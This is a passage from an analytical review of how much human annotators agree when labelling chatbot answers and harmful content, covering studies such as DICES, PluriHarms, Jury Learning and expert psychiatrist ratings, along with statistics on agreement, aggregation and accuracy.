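The averages help distinguish random error from shared bias. For the app, 22% of annotators changed their scores by more than 30 points, but the averages hardly differed because some people raised their scores and others lowered them. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, so annotators tended to change their scores in the same direction. The first wording includes "ignoring alarms", while the second asks about maximising power output and may sound less like sabotage. Either the prompts were not quite equivalent or the wording biased most annotators in the same direction.

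In the four pairs of prompts that were not equivalent, the supposedly less harmful prompt scored more than 15 points higher in 8% of the pairs of scores. Together with the gaps of more than 30 points on equivalent prompts, these make up 78 of the 673 pairs of scores, or 12%. This is a more cautious estimate of serious inconsistency than 36%, but it still depends on one researcher's view of which prompts were equivalent or worse.

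### What filtering did to the harm labels

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency differently here than with those seven pairs. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same size drawn from that annotator's own scores. A ratio well below 1 means that the annotator gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme.

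Dividing by a person's own variation partly corrects for people who use only the top of the scale, but the ratio can still make careful annotators look inconsistent. Suppose one annotator scores five privacy prompts at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they range from a question about public records to a request for help with stalking. Another scores all five at 90 because they concern privacy. If both annotators' scores vary equally across the whole dataset, the second will appear more consistent, although the first may have read the prompts more closely.

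To see what filtering would do, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. They compared draws from all annotators with draws from only the half with lower ratios, so the filter removed more than a few extreme cases. The appendix reports that 17 prompts changed their majority label when only the more consistent half remained, and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did. Some changes were to be expected because the two halves' averages differed by 13 points, which can easily put a prompt near 50 on different sides of the line.

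In the earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the data generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than others but still better than none, and leaving out labellers who agreed less with the researchers did not help. Filtering may affect harm ratings differently, because summaries are less likely to provoke disagreements about values.

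A developer also can't easily screen out inconsistent people in advance. Age, education, politics and other traits did little to predict the ratio among 97 PluriHarms annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues instead recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and giving each person at least 15 to 20 repeats. They estimate this would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. Exact repeats would avoid most disputes about whether two prompts are equivalent.

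### Prompts with several acceptable answers

Two annotators who choose different answers might both be content with either one, but a forced choice hides this. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three chatbot answers was acceptable, without making them choose the best. One of their examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

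Three participants judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and in 70% of cases a participant accepted more than one answer. For 85 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support. For those prompts, a developer who kept only the most widely accepted answer would have discarded another that most participants also accepted.

The 79% is weak evidence that participants agreed on which answers were acceptable, because it mostly reflects how readily they accepted answers. They accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. Several answers had unanimous support on 21.5% of prompts, only slightly more than the roughly 18% expected by chance.

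Chua and colleagues also found that choosing one winner per prompt made answers in the first position look dominant. Those answers won on 57 prompts, compared with 36 for the second position and 14 for the third, although the second position had slightly more acceptances in total. The tie-breaking rule could account for much of the first position's lead, because 44 prompts had no unique winner.

The case for asking about acceptability holds despite these problems. If most people accept both answers about independence, a label that only ranks the answers leaves that out, and the developer may want to know it. Asking separately whether each answer is acceptable would record it. Chua and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their data, so their study does not show how much the extra question would change a model's answers.

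### How combining ratings changes the trained model

In a study by Ali and colleagues, at least two people, and 3.1 on average, rated each of 1,761 prompt-answer pairs on a five-point scale. The ratings differed for about 85% of the pairs. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven small models with direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on better and worse answers without a separate reward model. An AI judge then scored the toxicity of the models' outputs.

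| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| First rater only | 0.146 |
| Only pairs with complete agreement | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and they conclude that disagreement carries useful information. If three people rate an answer's toxicity at 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating of 2 ignores the third person's strong objection, while the average of 3 partly reflects it.

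The amount of training data may explain some of the differences. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 toxicity ratings, while combining them gives at most one for each of the 1,761 pairs. Requiring complete agreement leaves about 15% of the pairs, or roughly 260, so its poor result is not good evidence that agreed items are uninformative. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more convincing, because both give at most one rating per pair. But majority voting can still give fewer ratings, since there is no majority when three people give three different ratings.

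Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. Ali and colleagues created the shorter scales by converting participants' five-point ratings, and dropped neutral ratings from the two-point version. The experiment shows what a developer loses by simplifying existing ratings, but people who had only two options from the start might have answered differently.

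Who gave the ratings also affected the models, though less than some technical choices did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The difference between averaging and majority voting was 0.071, about twice as large. The way a developer combines ratings can therefore change the model substantially, even when the group of annotators is balanced.

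Lower toxicity does not by itself show that a method represents annotators better. If most of them found blunt language acceptable, a model that avoided it completely would get a good toxicity score but would not match their preferences. The AI judge agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 responses, which supports its use as a measure of toxicity. To find out which method best reflects the annotators' views, a developer would have to show the trained models' answers to new people from the same population and ask what they think.

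## Agreement among people who label content as harmful

Unlike annotators who compare two chatbot answers, annotators who label harm usually judge one item at a time. Most items in ordinary use are harmless, so raw agreement makes the annotators seem more consistent than they are, as it does whenever one label is rare. Researchers therefore tend to select items that are likely to divide people, and their agreement figures describe difficult cases rather than ordinary use.

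Raters may disagree about harm because one has missed something, or because both have noticed it and only one thinks it harmful. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Some raters who answered "safe" may not have recognised the reference to racist killings, and an explanation might have changed their minds. Others may have recognised it but thought the chatbot had done no harm because it had obviously missed the point. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so the gap between Black and White raters is probably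 larger than usual.

### The DICES conversations

The conversation comes from DICES, a collection built to study disagreement about chatbot safety. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes two sets of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In the smaller set, 123 people in the United States judged the chatbot's last reply in each of 350 conversations. The researchers aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, formed by combining three age groups with four racial or ethnic groups. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation, whereas most labelling tasks collect three to five.

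Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question. Just over 60% of the ratings were safe, 33% were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

The rule is reasonable, since one serious fault is enough to make a reply unsafe, but it magnifies the effect of careless mistakes. A rater with an independent 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question would label 28% of safe conversations unsafe. The rule can also hide disagreement, because two raters count as agreeing even if one objects to a medical falsehood and the other to a political endorsement.

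In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha for these ratings, both within each demographic group and between that group and everyone else.

| Group | Raters | Alpha within the group | Alpha with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 47 | 0.187 | 0.175 |
| Women | 57 | 0.160 | 0.175 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 |
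| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 |

The figures for men and women imply an alpha of about 0.17 for all 104 raters. Given that alpha and how often the raters used each label, two raters would have given the same label to roughly 57% of conversations, compared with 48% by chance.

Other measures gave much higher figures, and Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the data having twice as many safe labels as unsafe ones. But 57% is low even without a correction. One of the other measures, the share of raters who chose the most popular label, is never lower than the share of pairs that match.

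If we treat 0.17 as the reliability of one rater, the average of all 104 raters would have a reliability of about 0.96, but the average of five would have a reliability of only 0.51. A developer who hired five people would often get a different answer from a second group of five.

### Differences between demographic groups

Most groups in the table agreed among themselves about as much as they agreed with outsiders, which offers little support for the idea that raters disagree mainly because they belong to different groups. In this dataset, white men were the only group that agreed with one another significantly more than with outsiders after a correction for testing many groups. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute this to the men's strong preference for "safe", which the men chose nearly three times as often as "unsafe", but the group had only nine raters.

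A simple comparison of racial groups can mislead if, for example, the White raters are also older. Homan and colleagues therefore combined both DICES sets, with 252 raters from the United States and India, in a statistical model that estimates the effects of race, gender, age and education together. The model also allows some raters to be stricter than others and some conversations to be worse than others.

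With these controls, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect, but some combinations did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to do so. Age also had a strong effect, but the paper reports its direction inconsistently. One passage reports fewer "safe" ratings from older raters, while another reports that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe".

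The severity of the conversation seemed to affect Indigenous raters' answers most. Their estimated chance of answering "unsafe" rose by 33 percentage points, from 20% for conversations that experts considered benign to 53% for extreme ones, compared with 11 points for White raters. But the study included only ten Indigenous raters, from very different peoples. Adding combinations of traits to the model also left the share of variation it explained at 60.4%. Even if the combinations have real effects, they would barely help a developer predict a rating.

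### Prompts written to fall near the boundary

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset of requests to a chatbot rather than conversations. It is the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters gave equivalent prompts very different scores. Li, Mire and colleagues started with 5,692 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. They had a language model write 11 versions of each, from completely benign to unambiguously harmful, and had other models label the harmful actions, effects and human values involved. They then used a search algorithm to pick 150 prompts on varied topics, with targets of 64% from the three middle levels of harm and 2% from the two extremes.

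The researchers recruited 100 people in the United States through Prolific, and each rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top. Participants placed everything else according to their own values. No point on the scale meant that the chatbot should refuse, so a person who scored a prompt 40 and another who scored it 60 may have wanted the same response to it.

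The level of harm each prompt was written to have correlated with the ratings at 0.59, and ratings varied most for those meant to be moderately or fairly harmful. One question that divided people was which objects academic literature most often mentions in self-harm incidents. Either a student or someone at risk might ask this.

Li and colleagues then tested what predicted the ratings. Features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variation. Prompts involving harm to children, self-harm or crime received higher ratings, while those involving psychological and social harms tended to receive lower ones. Raters' traits explained only 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. People who had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. The researchers point out that most of the variation was between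 prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain.

A person's own earlier ratings were much more informative. The researchers asked GPT-4.1 to predict people's ratings of 50 prompts. Its average error was 26.3 points with no examples. The error fell to 25.4 when the model was given the group's average ratings of the other 100 prompts, and to 19.6 when it was given the person's own ratings of those prompts. People therefore differ in ways that are stable enough to predict but that a demographic questionnaire mostly misses. Part of the improvement may come from learning that someone habitually gives high scores, which doesn't necessarily mean that they object to more content.

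### A jury of predicted ratings

Some developers may want to choose whose judgment a harm classifier follows instead of accepting the majority view of whoever labelled the data. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for this and tested it on 107,620 social media comments. Five people from a pool of 17,280 had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9% of the time.

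The system first learns to predict how each of these people would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's earlier ratings, and traits such as race, gender and politics. A developer then specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example by reserving four seats for Black women. For each new comment, the system randomly draws 100 juries with that makeup, predicts every juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury. The verdict is the median of the 100 averages. If there were only five juries, with averages of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.6, the verdict would be 1.1, which counts as toxic. The developer would also see that two of the five juries had judged the comment non-toxic.

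Jury learning predicted individual ratings fairly accurately. A standard classifier, which makes one prediction for everyone, was off by an average of 0.90 points. Adding group traits reduced the error to 0.81, and adding information about the individual reduced it to 0.61, so individual information again helped more than group traits. Among the racial groups tested, the standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

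Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, 16 of whom made usable choices, to choose juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that among the original annotators, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries changed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions. Pairs of annotators had disagreed more often about the comments whose classification changed (46.4%) than about the rest (37.2%).

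The 13.6% combines the effect of the juries' composition with the effect of the two systems' different ways of predicting ratings. Isolating the effect of composition would require comparing the moderators' juries with juries that mirrored the original annotators, using the same prediction model for both. The study shows that the choice of labellers and method can change the classification of roughly one comment in seven, but it does not show which classifications were better.

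### What the word "jury" leaves out

The jurors in this system never see the comment, hear no evidence or argument, and can't ask what a phrase means. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that they borrowed only two features of a real jury, the group vote and the selection of jurors. The selection also differs from a court's, where both sides take part, because here the developer can choose every juror.

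In a real jury, one person could explain the lynching reference to the others. Jury learning can count that person's predicted objection, but the objection can't change the other jurors' predicted labels. The lack of discussion also has a benefit, because predicted jurors can't push one another towards more extreme views, as mock jurors did when they discussed punitive damages.

The voting rule can also matter as much as the jury's composition. Suppose nine jurors would rate a comment 0 and three would rate it 4. Under majority vote the comment would be harmless, nine to three, but its average rating is exactly 1, which the system counts as toxic. A developer may want to give strong objections this extra weight when abuse is aimed at a small group, but that decision is separate from choosing who sits on the jury.

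### Whether experts restore agreement

If lay raters disagree because they miss harms or misunderstand the rules, experts should agree more. DICES allows a rough comparison of lay and expert judgments, because a trust and safety specialist also labelled each of the 350 conversations and five others checked the label. The crowd's majority differed from this label in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. This imbalance suggests that the crowd either had a higher threshold for harm or missed things that the experts noticed. These experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so they may have been applying a policy that the crowd knew in less detail.

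In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) examined whether three certified psychiatrists, working independently, agreed in their ratings of chatbot replies. Four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, produced 360 replies to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis, eating disorders and ADHD. After a 90-minute session to practise using the scales, the psychiatrists rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria, without knowing which chatbot had written it.

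| Criterion | Reliability of one psychiatrist (ICC) | Reliability of the average of three (ICC) | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
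| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

An intraclass correlation below 0.40 is poor by a common guideline, and every criterion fell below that level for a single psychiatrist. The psychiatrists also tended to disagree more where mistakes could be most serious. Scores differed from the three psychiatrists' average by about 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for replies about ADHD. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although replies that might reinforce hallucinations had a slightly higher figure.

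Alpha for boundaries was negative, which can happen even when raters don't rank the replies in opposite orders. For example, alpha is negative if one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. The psychiatrists' ratings were close to this pattern, as Rater A averaged 3.8, while Rater C averaged 2.1 and gave 92% of the replies a 2.

In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would keep the person talking and lead them to seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, Expert C gave high marks for boundaries only when the chatbot explicitly said that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied with the boundaries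 if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects clinical philosophies rather than error, and that more training would not remove it. The interviews make this convincing for boundaries, where Expert C's rule fits the scores closely, but it is less certain for the other criteria. Only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so the study can't distinguish the effect of a philosophy from one person's strictness. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so it also can't show how consistent each one was.

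The direction of the harm scale is also unclear. The article first defines 5 as the best score on every criterion, but later treats high harm scores as indicating more harm. Expert C averaged more than 4.7 on both harm criteria, so C thought the replies were either very safe or very dangerous. If the psychiatrists were also unsure which way the scale ran, that could explain some of their disagreement. And if C found nearly all the replies safe, the replies differed little in harm, which lowers an intraclass correlation even when raters are careful.

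The study shows that hiring qualified people is not enough to produce agreement. It had no lay raters, so it doesn't show that psychiatrists agree less than the public would. The writers who judged AI prose agreed with each other much more, perhaps because they had trained in similar programmes and shared a standard. The three psychiatrists had different specialities and patients, and had no common standard, at least for replies from a chatbot.

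### Keeping disagreement and drawing a line

Many of these researchers argue that developers should keep disagreement in their data instead of reducing it to one label. A majority label doesn't show how divided the raters were or whether most objections came from the people a comment targets. Averages can also mislead. If Expert A gives a reply 4 for boundaries and Expert C gives it 2, the average of 3 represents neither expert's view of what a chatbot should say about itself. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, storing it with their ratings, and sending the most disputed replies for human review.

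Not all disagreement among annotators is worth preserving. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to separate differences in perspective from problems such as poor training. Ghafouri and colleagues add that even a sophisticated statistical model of annotators' errors won't by itself distinguish people who hold different values from people who have no settled view. A developer who keeps every rating may therefore treat some mistakes and guesses as if they reflected annotators' values.

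The main practical objection is that a deployed system still has to answer a request or refuse it. Gordon and colleagues accept that many tasks need a single decision, so their system returns a verdict as well as the spread of verdicts across juries. One alternative is to set a separate threshold for each user, which the PluriHarms predictions suggest is partly feasible. This makes sense for crude jokes, where the user is the person most likely to be offended, but much less sense for instructions for making a poison, because the people at risk are not the ones who set the threshold.

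A single line does not require a single label, though. Suppose a developer thinks that letting a harmful reply through is c times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If p is the probability that the reply is harmful, blocking it is better when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 20% when c = 4. A developer who kept only majority labels could not apply the 20% threshold, because a reply that 30% of raters called unsafe would be stored as "safe".

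The formula works best when raters are uncertain about a fact, such as whether the instructions would produce a working poison, and the share who say "unsafe" is a good estimate of the probability of harm. If raters disagree about values and 30% say "unsafe", that figure is the share of people who object, not the probability of harm. The developer then has to decide how large a minority should be able to block a reply.

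For a service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, Jafari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experts whose approach suits it. The same method is risky for a general chatbot, which may not be able to tell a user casually asking about ways to cope with stress from one in immediate danger.

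## The figures compared, and what they imply for labelling tasks

Three psychiatrists hardly agreed about how harmful a chatbot's replies were, while pairs of paid labellers chose the same summary 72% of the time. The difference doesn't show that the labellers were better at their job, because agreement depends on the task, how many answers are possible, and which items and people the researchers keep. One recent study of expert judgment shows how much this selection can matter by giving its figures before and after it.

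### From 53% to 77% agreement

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to judge 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues wanted to test whether AI models can judge research, so they needed labels that other experts would accept.

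At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same prompt, another researcher shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. Much of the increase comes from selection, because a pair qualified only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. The best AI model in the study matched the labels 60% of the time.

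The 77% is an estimate because many pairs combine proposals for different prompts, and often no other researcher had scored both. For each proposal, Baig and colleagues randomly chose the score of one of the two researchers who had not discussed it with the labeller, then counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred. The two scores can come from different people, one of whom may score more generously. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

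### The figures side by side

The table compares these results with those from the earlier cases. In the raw column, "about" marks figures calculated from kappa or, for the telescope images, from a model that White and Peek fitted to the votes. In the chance-corrected column, it mostly marks figures calculated by assuming that raters chose both answers equally often.

| Task | Who is compared with whom | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement | Outside standard |
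|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trials, 1950s | Jury with judge | 78% | 0.43 | Guilt, rarely known for certain |
| Criminal trials, 2000–01 | Jury with judge | 75% | 0.36 | Guilt, rarely known for certain |
| Similar cases decided online | Group with itself | 63% | – | None |
| Music infringement, 17 cases | Listener with court | 58% | about 0.16 | Court rulings, some disputed |
| Quality of prose, AI given instructions only | Two expert readers | about 77% | 0.41 | None |
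| Quality of prose, AI given instructions only | Two lay readers | about 55% | 0.08 | None |
| Most similar of six telescope images | Two paid raters | about 51% | 0.41 | Only for identical images |
| Most similar of three telescope images | Two paid raters | about 47% | 0.20 | Only for identical images |
| Better of two summaries | Two labellers | 72% | about 0.44 | Only for factual accuracy |
| Better chatbot answer, InstructGPT | Two labellers | about 73% | about 0.46 | Only for factual accuracy |
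| Better chatbot answer, Anthropic | Researcher with crowd worker | about 63% | about 0.26 | Only for factual accuracy |
| Safety of chatbot replies, DICES | Two crowd raters | about 57% | 0.17 | Effects on users, not observed |
| Toxicity of comments | Two crowd raters | 64% | – | None |
| Likelihood of harm to patients | Three psychiatrists | – | −0.01 | Effects on patients, not observed |
| Research proposals, unfiltered | Two researchers | 53% | about 0.06 | Results of the research, not carried out |
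| Research proposals, filtered | Label with other researchers | 77% | about 0.54 | Results of the research, not carried out |

Judges and juries agreed in about 75% of trials, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The similarity is a coincidence. The first figure measures agreement between a professional and a group that has sat through a full trial and deliberated, whereas the second measures agreement between two individuals who have each read a short text. Judges and juries both usually convicted, so they would have agreed in 61% of trials by chance, while two labellers who choose each answer equally often would agree by chance on 50% of comparisons. Groups of twelve labellers would probably agree more often than single labellers do, so the two figures can't show which task is harder.

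The number of options also affects how much agreement chance produces. The telescope raters chose the same image about 51% of the time, slightly less often than lay readers chose the same passage. But the telescope raters had six options, so chance would have produced only about 17% agreement, and their kappa was five times that of the lay readers.

The music row compares people with a standard, not with each other. If two listeners are each right 58% of the time and their errors are independent, they would agree only 51% of the time. Two raters who agree 58% of the time could each be right 70% of the time.

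OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT may have agreed more than Anthropic's partly because OpenAI chose people who thought like its researchers. OpenAI tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, while Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement (Coyne 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*).

A few rows do allow a fair comparison. The expert and lay readers judged the same kind of passages under the same conditions, so the difference between 0.41 and 0.08 is due to the readers. The two studies of judges and juries, done about half a century apart, asked nearly the same question.

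### From agreement to accuracy

A developer usually wants to know how often the labels are right. Raw agreement can answer this for two-way labels under some strong assumptions: every item has a correct label, each rater is right with the same probability p on every item, and raters' errors are independent. Two raters then agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement A is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

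Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A majority of three is right when all three raters are right or exactly two are, which has probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

| Raw agreement | Accuracy of one rater | Accuracy of three votes |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 68% |
| 63% | 75% | 85% |
| 73% | 84% | 93% |
| 83% | 91% | 98% |

On these assumptions, the chance that a rater is right is higher than the chance that two raters agree, because two raters disagree if just one of them is wrong. A majority vote of three raters from the pool with 63% agreement would be slightly more accurate than a single rater from the pool with 73%. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore get more accurate labels by hiring more raters than by looking for more consistent ones.

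But the equation has a second solution. Raters who are wrong 84% of the time would also agree on 73% of items. The calculation assumes that raters do better than chance, which the agreement figure can't confirm.

The formula also assumes two equally accurate raters, which makes it hard to apply to research proposals. Baig and colleagues describe 77% as the accuracy of expert humans, which assumes that their own labels are always right. If the labels were only as accurate as the other researchers, both would be right about 87% of the time. If there is a correct answer at all, the other researchers' accuracy probably lies between 77% and 87%.

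### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose some stories retell a novel's plot in completely new words, and raters tend to look for shared wording. Each rater might be right about those stories only 40% of the time. A majority vote among three raters would then be right 35% of the time, among eleven 25%, and among 101 about 2%. Accuracy falls because adding votes makes the majority more likely to match what most raters think, which is wrong for these stories.

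Errors across the whole dataset are then no longer independent. If one rater misses the copying in a story, the story is more likely to be one of the misleading ones, so the next rater is more likely to miss it too. White and Peek found this on a few of their hardest pages, where all three raters passed over a rotated copy of the reference image and chose a different image.

All three datasets in the next table would have 73% agreement, so a developer who sees that figure does not know which kind of dataset produced it. In the last dataset, raters are right 88% of the time on ordinary items and 40% of the time on misleading ones.

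| Dataset | One rater | Three votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items equally hard | 84% | 93% | over 99% |
| 46% obvious items, 54% toss-ups | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 80% ordinary items, 20% misleading items | 78% | 84% | 85% |

Extra votes don't change accuracy in the second dataset, because nobody can do better than guess on the toss-ups. In the third, they raise accuracy on the ordinary items but lower it on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy peaks at about 85% with seven votes and then slowly falls towards 80%.

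Real datasets seem less favourable than the first row. For the Reddit summaries, taking the majority vote of three labellers improved agreement with researchers by less than it would have if the votes were independent. Difficulty also varied among the telescope images. Raters chose the best match 98.5% of the time when it was clearly closer than the others, but only about 58% when another image was almost as close. These figures measure consistency more than accuracy, because White and Peek inferred which image was closest from the raters' own choices.

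Collecting three votes per item would not help the developer tell the three datasets apart. With two possible labels, 73% agreement means that three raters are unanimous on 59.5% of items, whatever causes the disagreement. Five votes would be more informative, splitting three to two on about 18% of items in the first dataset, 34% in the second and 21% in the third. The developer could then spot the toss-ups but could easily overlook the misleading items. Finding those requires some items with known answers that resemble the difficult ones, such as stories whose authors have admitted to reusing a plot.

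### Hiding the source

Researchers have tested how revealing a work's source affects both mock jurors and paid online participants. Haverals and Martin found that correct authorship labels made readers less likely to choose an AI passage. Labels may also affect originality ratings. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for novelty, beauty and meaning when they were labelled as AI-generated. The same paper describes a "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written content less when they believe it is mixed with human writing, which is a reason to be especially careful with labels in a mixed dataset.

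A source label can also increase disagreement without changing the average rating much. Todasco and Cesare found no reliable average effect of naming an AI rather than a human as the author of a short story, but people who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story when it carried an AI's name. People who liked AI showed little or no difference. If raters like these labelled a dataset, part of their disagreement would come from their attitudes to AI rather than from the stories.

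There is therefore good evidence for hiding the source when the question doesn't depend on it, but raters will still guess. In *Beauty Is Human* (2026), people judged whether a human or an AI system had made each of 50 pictures. Among those who had named a picture called "Angel Woman" as their favourite, 80% thought a human had made it, compared with 45% of the others. Loving a picture may lead people to think a human made it, or the belief may come first and increase their liking. A developer can ask raters to guess the source after they finish rating, then check whether their guesses predict their ratings.

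### Asking separate questions

Since *Arnstein*, courts have asked separately whether the defendant copied and whether the works are too similar. The experimental evidence for separating these questions comes mainly from mock jurors. In Avery and Schuster's experiment, saying that AI had made an advertisement changed judgments of substantial similarity about twice as much as judgments of how alike the pictures looked. A single question about copying would have mixed the two judgments. But the experiment did not compare one combined question with two separate ones, so it supports separating them only indirectly.

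Coyne makes a related argument about annotators, though without an experiment. An annotator might extend the developer's judgment to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have some authority to decide how the system should behave. The wording of a question can suggest any of these roles. "Which best fits company policy?" asks for the developer's view, "Would most people find this offensive?" asks about the public, and "Should the system be able to produce this?" asks for a decision. An instruction to check that an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves the role unclear, and Coyne suggests such instructions may partly explain low agreement.

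Coyne therefore recommends splitting a label into separate dimensions and choosing raters, instructions and checks for each. For the lighthouse story, raters would answer separate questions about similarity and derivation. A developer could test whether this helps by giving half the raters those two questions and the other half a single question about copying. If answers to the single question followed similarity alone, it would be a poor measure of derivation.

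### Comparisons instead of open-ended scales

Mock jurors agreed much better on a bounded punishment scale than on dollar awards, which had no upper limit. Annotators rarely use dollars, but they may use even a five-point scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared ratings with pairwise choices for aesthetic judgments. One annotator's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators.

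Choosing between two items removes many of these differences. When annotators made pairwise choices, their individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. But annotators differed in how often they called a tie. Some never did, while one did so on almost 26% of pairs, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group.

Smaller studies are less consistent. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them directly. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took about 14 seconds for a comparison and 25 for a rating, but comparisons raised agreement for some of them and lowered it for others.

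These results support using comparisons when a developer needs a ranking. A comparison can't show whether either item is acceptable, because both answers may be dangerous. For a label such as "harmful", the developer also needs some ratings against fixed examples, as in PluriHarms.

### Discussion before voting

Most of the evidence on discussion comes from mock juries and online groups. Discussion made punitive awards more extreme and online juries more consistent, while groups at a public event used it to improve their factual estimates. The study of research proposals is closer to labelling, although its raters were experts. It measured agreement before and after discussion:

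| Preferences counted | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with the two who had taken part in a separate discussion. This precaution matters because people who have just talked may agree only because one has persuaded the other. By this measure, discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement rose only for the most confident judgments, so discussion may have helped people recognise when they had good reason to be confident.

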